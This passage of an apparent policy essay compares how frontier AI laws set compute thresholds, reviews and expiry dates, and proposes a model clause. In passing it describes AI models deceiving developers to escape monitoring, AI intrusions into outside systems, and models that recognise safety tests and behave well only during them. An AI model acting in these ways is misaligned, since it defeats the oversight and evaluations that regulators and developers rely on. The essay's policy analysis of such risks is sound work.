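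| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500m revenue for the main duties | Legislature | Yearly recommendations on the definitions from January 2027 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Legislature | Yearly report from January 2028, with any recommended changes | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Legislature | Yearly report from January 2029, with any recommended changes | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, up or down, unless the European Parliament or Council objects | Full evaluation every four years from 2029 | None for the Act; the Commission's power runs for five years and renews itself unless the Parliament or Council objects |
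| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100m training cost | A state agency for compute; only the legislature for cost, apart from inflation | Yearly update of the compute threshold | None |

According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, an earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The bill's sponsors gave this up to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology must make recommendations each year, but the legislature does not have to respond to them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

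The final text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) lets a new state office require developers to report or publish more than the Act does, but the office cannot change the compute or revenue threshold. The office and its Californian counterpart can also accept reports made under a federal law that is at least as strict, but must stop accepting them if the federal law no longer meets that standard.

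So far the states have made larger changes quickly, by passing new statutes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 and a complete replacement three months later, before either had taken effect. Seven weeks after that, a state senator introduced a bill to have third parties verify that developers comply (New York State Senate, 2026). But this speed may reflect the unusual political attention AI is receiving. Parliament also moved quickly in 1896, once it was paying attention to motorists.

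The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the model's developer extra duties. The European Commission can raise or lower that threshold. It can also apply the duties to a particular model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mostly on other subjects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports.

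The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

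Opponents of state regulation have proposed a time limit too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### The cost floor in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have let officials change one of its two thresholds but not the other. As reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From January 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, while the cost threshold would only have followed inflation.

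Lindsey explains the flaw in a footnote to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*. The agency could have raised the compute threshold to exempt some models costing more than $100 million, but it could not have extended the law to the growing number that cost less.

Some simple algebra shows why. Let *F* be the number of operations used in training, *c* the price of one operation, *T* the compute threshold and *K* the cost floor. The bill covered a model only if:

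*F* > *T* and *F* × *c* > *K*

The real threshold was therefore the larger of *T* and *K*/*c*. As computing gets cheaper, *K*/*c* rises, and once it exceeds *T*, lowering *T* changes nothing.

The next table applies this to the cost projection that Lindsey cites for 2024 to 2029. It assumes a steady fall of about 27.5 per cent a year and inflation of 3 per cent from 2026.

| Year training begins | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Cost floor | Smallest training run covered |
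|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155m | $100m | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $112m | $100m | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $81m | $103m | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $59m | $106m | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | $43m | $109m | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $31m | $113m | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 for about $135 million, so the bill covers it. In 2026 a competitor trains a model with the same compute for $98 million, and the bill does not cover it. The agency gains its power in 2027 and cuts the compute threshold to 10²⁵, but a third model with as much compute as the first two now costs $71 million and is still exempt. If the agency instead raises the threshold to 2 × 10²⁶, the bill covers fewer models, so in practice officials could only have loosened the rule.

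Real prices may have fallen faster than this. Lindsey cites a report that in early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used slightly under 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The figure comes second-hand from a business professor who said Anthropic's press team supplied it.

The cost floor, which exempts cheaper models, makes some sense if legislators wanted to watch the companies at the frontier, because a run of 10²⁶ operations may be routine by 2029. It also protects small firms. The floor is harder to defend if the law was meant to prevent dangerous uses, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it is cheaper to train, and more people can then afford to train one. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that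 clause under industry pressure. The clause would have been hard to apply, since developers would have had to predict a model's abilities before training it.

SB 53 improves on the earlier approach by dropping the cost floor. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the main duties apply only to firms above a revenue threshold. This exempts small firms, but it also leaves a gap by exempting a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no sales. The law will also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

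### One expiry date for a whole law

Parliament renewed the Motor Car Act 1903 for more than two decades without adopting most of the reforms its own inquiry had recommended, so an expiry date alone does not make legislators improve a law. Still, Dickinson and Frazier's demand that supporters prove a law works before it is renewed is reasonable when nobody yet knows which rules work. Critics of a permanent law have to assemble a majority to remove a useless duty, and few legislators will spend much time on that.

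Utah included an expiry date in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The act was originally due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. The expiry date may well have prompted them to look at the law again, although they had only a year of experience to judge it by.

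The main objection is that expiry dates reward lobbying. A company that failed to stop a law gets a second chance on a date it knows in advance, and then it only has to delay renewal. Laws with wide support can also lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave American companies legal protection when they shared details of cyberattacks. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress could not agree on an extension before a government shutdown, and was revived only temporarily that November.

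Supporters of sunset clauses can reply that companies lobby against permanent laws too. Before SB 53 passed, its opponents had won a fivefold increase in the revenue threshold, a 90% cut in the maximum fine and the removal of independent audits. Renewal also gives safety campaigners a chance to ask for stricter rules.

A sunset clause favors a law's opponents, because the law expires if legislators do nothing. This is a particular problem for laws that reveal dangers. If the duty to report incidents lapsed, legislators would lose the evidence they needed to decide whether to bring it back. A sunset clause for the whole statute is therefore a poor choice for frontier AI law.

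### Reviews that legislators can ignore

The yearly reports under the three state laws have the same weakness as the Royal Commission of 1905, because nobody has to act on their recommendations. The European Commission must evaluate the AI Act regularly, but it has to propose amendments only if it thinks they are necessary.

The law could instead require legislators to vote on each of a review's recommendations by a set date, so that voters could see who rejected them. But a legislature can always change or ignore its own deadline, and no court is likely to order members to vote.

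A statute can avoid this problem by stating what happens if the legislature doesn't vote. The United States used such a rule to close military bases between 1988 and 2005. An independent commission listed the bases to close, and once the executive branch approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected all of it. Members who would never have voted to close a base in their own district could let the list pass. An AI agency's proposal for a new threshold could likewise take effect unless the legislature rejected it. The method suits thresholds better than new duties, which elected members should have to approve openly.

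Deadlines can also produce decisions that settle very little. The EU's duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed the main dates to 2027 and 2028.

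In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. One practical reason to wait was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But the deadline only forced legislators to choose a new date, not to decide whether the duties were right. A rule requiring legislators to decide should therefore limit how often and for how long they can postpone the decision.

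### Letting officials move a threshold both ways

From 1896, British officials could lower the 14 mph speed limit but could not raise it as cars improved. An AI threshold could turn out to be too low if it starts to cover ordinary business software, or too high if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, the June 2025 expert report on which California based SB 53, advised that lawmakers should be able to update thresholds and replace the metrics they are based on.

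Developers have good reason to worry about such a power. A training run can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so they want to know at the start which rules will apply. Victorian engine owners accepted stricter national rules largely to escape unpredictable local orders. Hochul had a related complaint about the first RAISE Act, which she said imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

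A statute can remove most of this uncertainty by limiting how far and how often the agency may move the threshold, and by applying each change only to training that starts after it.

Capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to guard against. A few developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and most of those developers would prefer a higher threshold. SB 1047 would have required a nine-member board to approve each change. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Lindsey doubts that such rules are enough when so few firms hold the expertise, and suggests outside advisory committees like those of the US Food and Drug Administration.

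Courts also offer some protection against industry influence if the agency has to publish its evidence and reasons. The airbag case showed that judges can stop an agency from dropping a rule without good reason, although having to justify its decisions also helped make NHTSA slow. Changing a numerical threshold should be faster, because it takes much less evidence than designing a crash test. Leaving the decision to legislators does not avoid industry influence, as the changes to SB 53 show.

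On balance, a two-way power is worth the risk if it is narrow. An agency that can change only who must file reports has less to offer a company than an agency that can approve or block the company's products.

### Reporting duties in place of fixed techniques

The 1896 rule requiring a bell "or other instrument" let car makers switch to horns, whereas the rule requiring a crew of three made sense only for heavy engines. The state AI laws are flexible in the way the bell rule was. They require each large developer to write its own framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. The statutes don't name any test or safety technique that could become obsolete.

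A developer can write itself an easy framework, or weaken a strict one as long as it gives reasons. Breaking the framework is an offence, but the maximum fine in California is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Publication still has some value, because customers, journalists and legislators can see when a company lowers its standards. Illinois also requires independent audits, which begin in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its own framework and the Act, but they do not have to judge whether its models are safe.

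A more serious problem is that the reporting duty may miss the incidents regulators most need to know about. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three define such an incident in nearly the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
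- A catastrophic risk results in harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The four intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably meet none of these definitions. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done. Anthropic published the cases anyway, but another developer could lawfully keep similar ones private.

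This gap is partly the result of a compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Developers would have had to report such cases within 72 hours.

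Legislators could require companies to report a specific kind of near miss, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission. Companies can reasonably object to a broad definition, because AI agents constantly make small mistakes and officials would receive too many trivial reports. New York's office may be able to add the specific requirement by regulation, because the Act lets it add reporting requirements that promote safety.

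### Different expiry dates for different duties

The old 20 mph speed limit had the same expiry date as the number plate requirement, but in 1934 Parliament gave the 30 mph limit its own. Separate expiry dates let legislators drop a failed rule and keep the rest.

AI laws already contain small provisions that end automatically. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing centre and dissolves it once it has delivered its report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes another by accident, because it reprints the state's long list of exemptions from its freedom of information law to keep incident reports confidential. One of these exemptions, for images from cameras that read number plates, ends in July 2028, while the others around it continue.

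Giving each duty its own expiry date has drawbacks. Some duties depend on others, so an audit of a developer's framework is pointless if the duty to have a framework has lapsed. Each date is also another occasion for lobbying, and the law can become as hard to follow as the Locomotives Act that Watson Rutherford complained about in 1912.

A statute can limit these problems by sorting its duties into two or three groups, with duties that depend on each other in the same group. The best way to sort them is by how specific they are. Duties that name a particular test or safeguard are the most likely to become obsolete, so they should expire first. Duties that produce evidence for the review should last at least until legislators have acted on the review.

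### A model clause

The clause below combines these choices for an imaginary law that takes effect on 1 January 2028:

1. This Act applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. The agency may raise or lower that number once a year, by a factor of no more than three, after publishing its evidence and inviting comments. A change applies only to training that begins at least 90 days later.
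3. Part A requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and near misses, and protect whistleblowers. It has no expiry date.
4. Part B requires developers to carry out the safety tests named in the schedule. It ends on 31 December 2030 unless the legislature renews it in a separate vote.
5. Part C lets the agency suspend the release of a dangerous model for up to 60 days. It ends on the same date unless the legislature votes to renew it. If the legislature has held no vote on Part C by then, it continues for one more year and then ends.
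6. By 31 March 2030 an independent reviewer must publish findings on each Part and recommend whether to keep, amend or repeal it.
7. When a Part ends, the other Parts continue and no earlier law revives.

If the legislature does nothing at all, the law changes as follows:

| Date | Effect of inaction |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2030 | The reviewer publishes the findings, and the law stays the same |
| 31 December 2030 | Part B ends, Part C continues for a year and Part A continues |
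| 31 December 2031 | Part C ends, while Part A and the agency's power over the threshold continue |

If the review finds that models have learned to recognise the tests in Part B and behave well only during them, the tests are useless and will lapse without the legislature having to pass a repeal bill. The main drawback of this design is that tests that work will also lapse if the legislature doesn't act. But their supporters would have nine months and a published report to help them argue for renewal, and developers would still have to report incidents if the tests lapsed.

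The agency might also leave the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If prices kept falling at the rate in the earlier projection, a training run of that size would cost about $16 million by 2031. Many more developers would have to file reports, and they would have a strong reason to ask the agency for a higher threshold. Because the clause has no cost floor, a fall in price alone would not exempt the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The agency would have to raise the threshold and publish its reasons.

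Letting the British Acts lapse was risky because it was unclear whether older rules would revive. Clause 7 removes that doubt. No clause can stop a future legislature from renewing every Part in one hurried bill, as Parliament did with its yearly list. But the legislature would have to pass that bill, because Part B ends if legislators do nothing.

Part C would be the most disputed. People who think an irreversible catastrophe is likely would want the power to suspend a release to be permanent, since it might lapse just before officials needed it. Others would think an emergency power over a whole industry should expire, and would object even to the extra year. The extra year at least prevents the power from lapsing by accident because of a government shutdown or a crowded legislative calendar.
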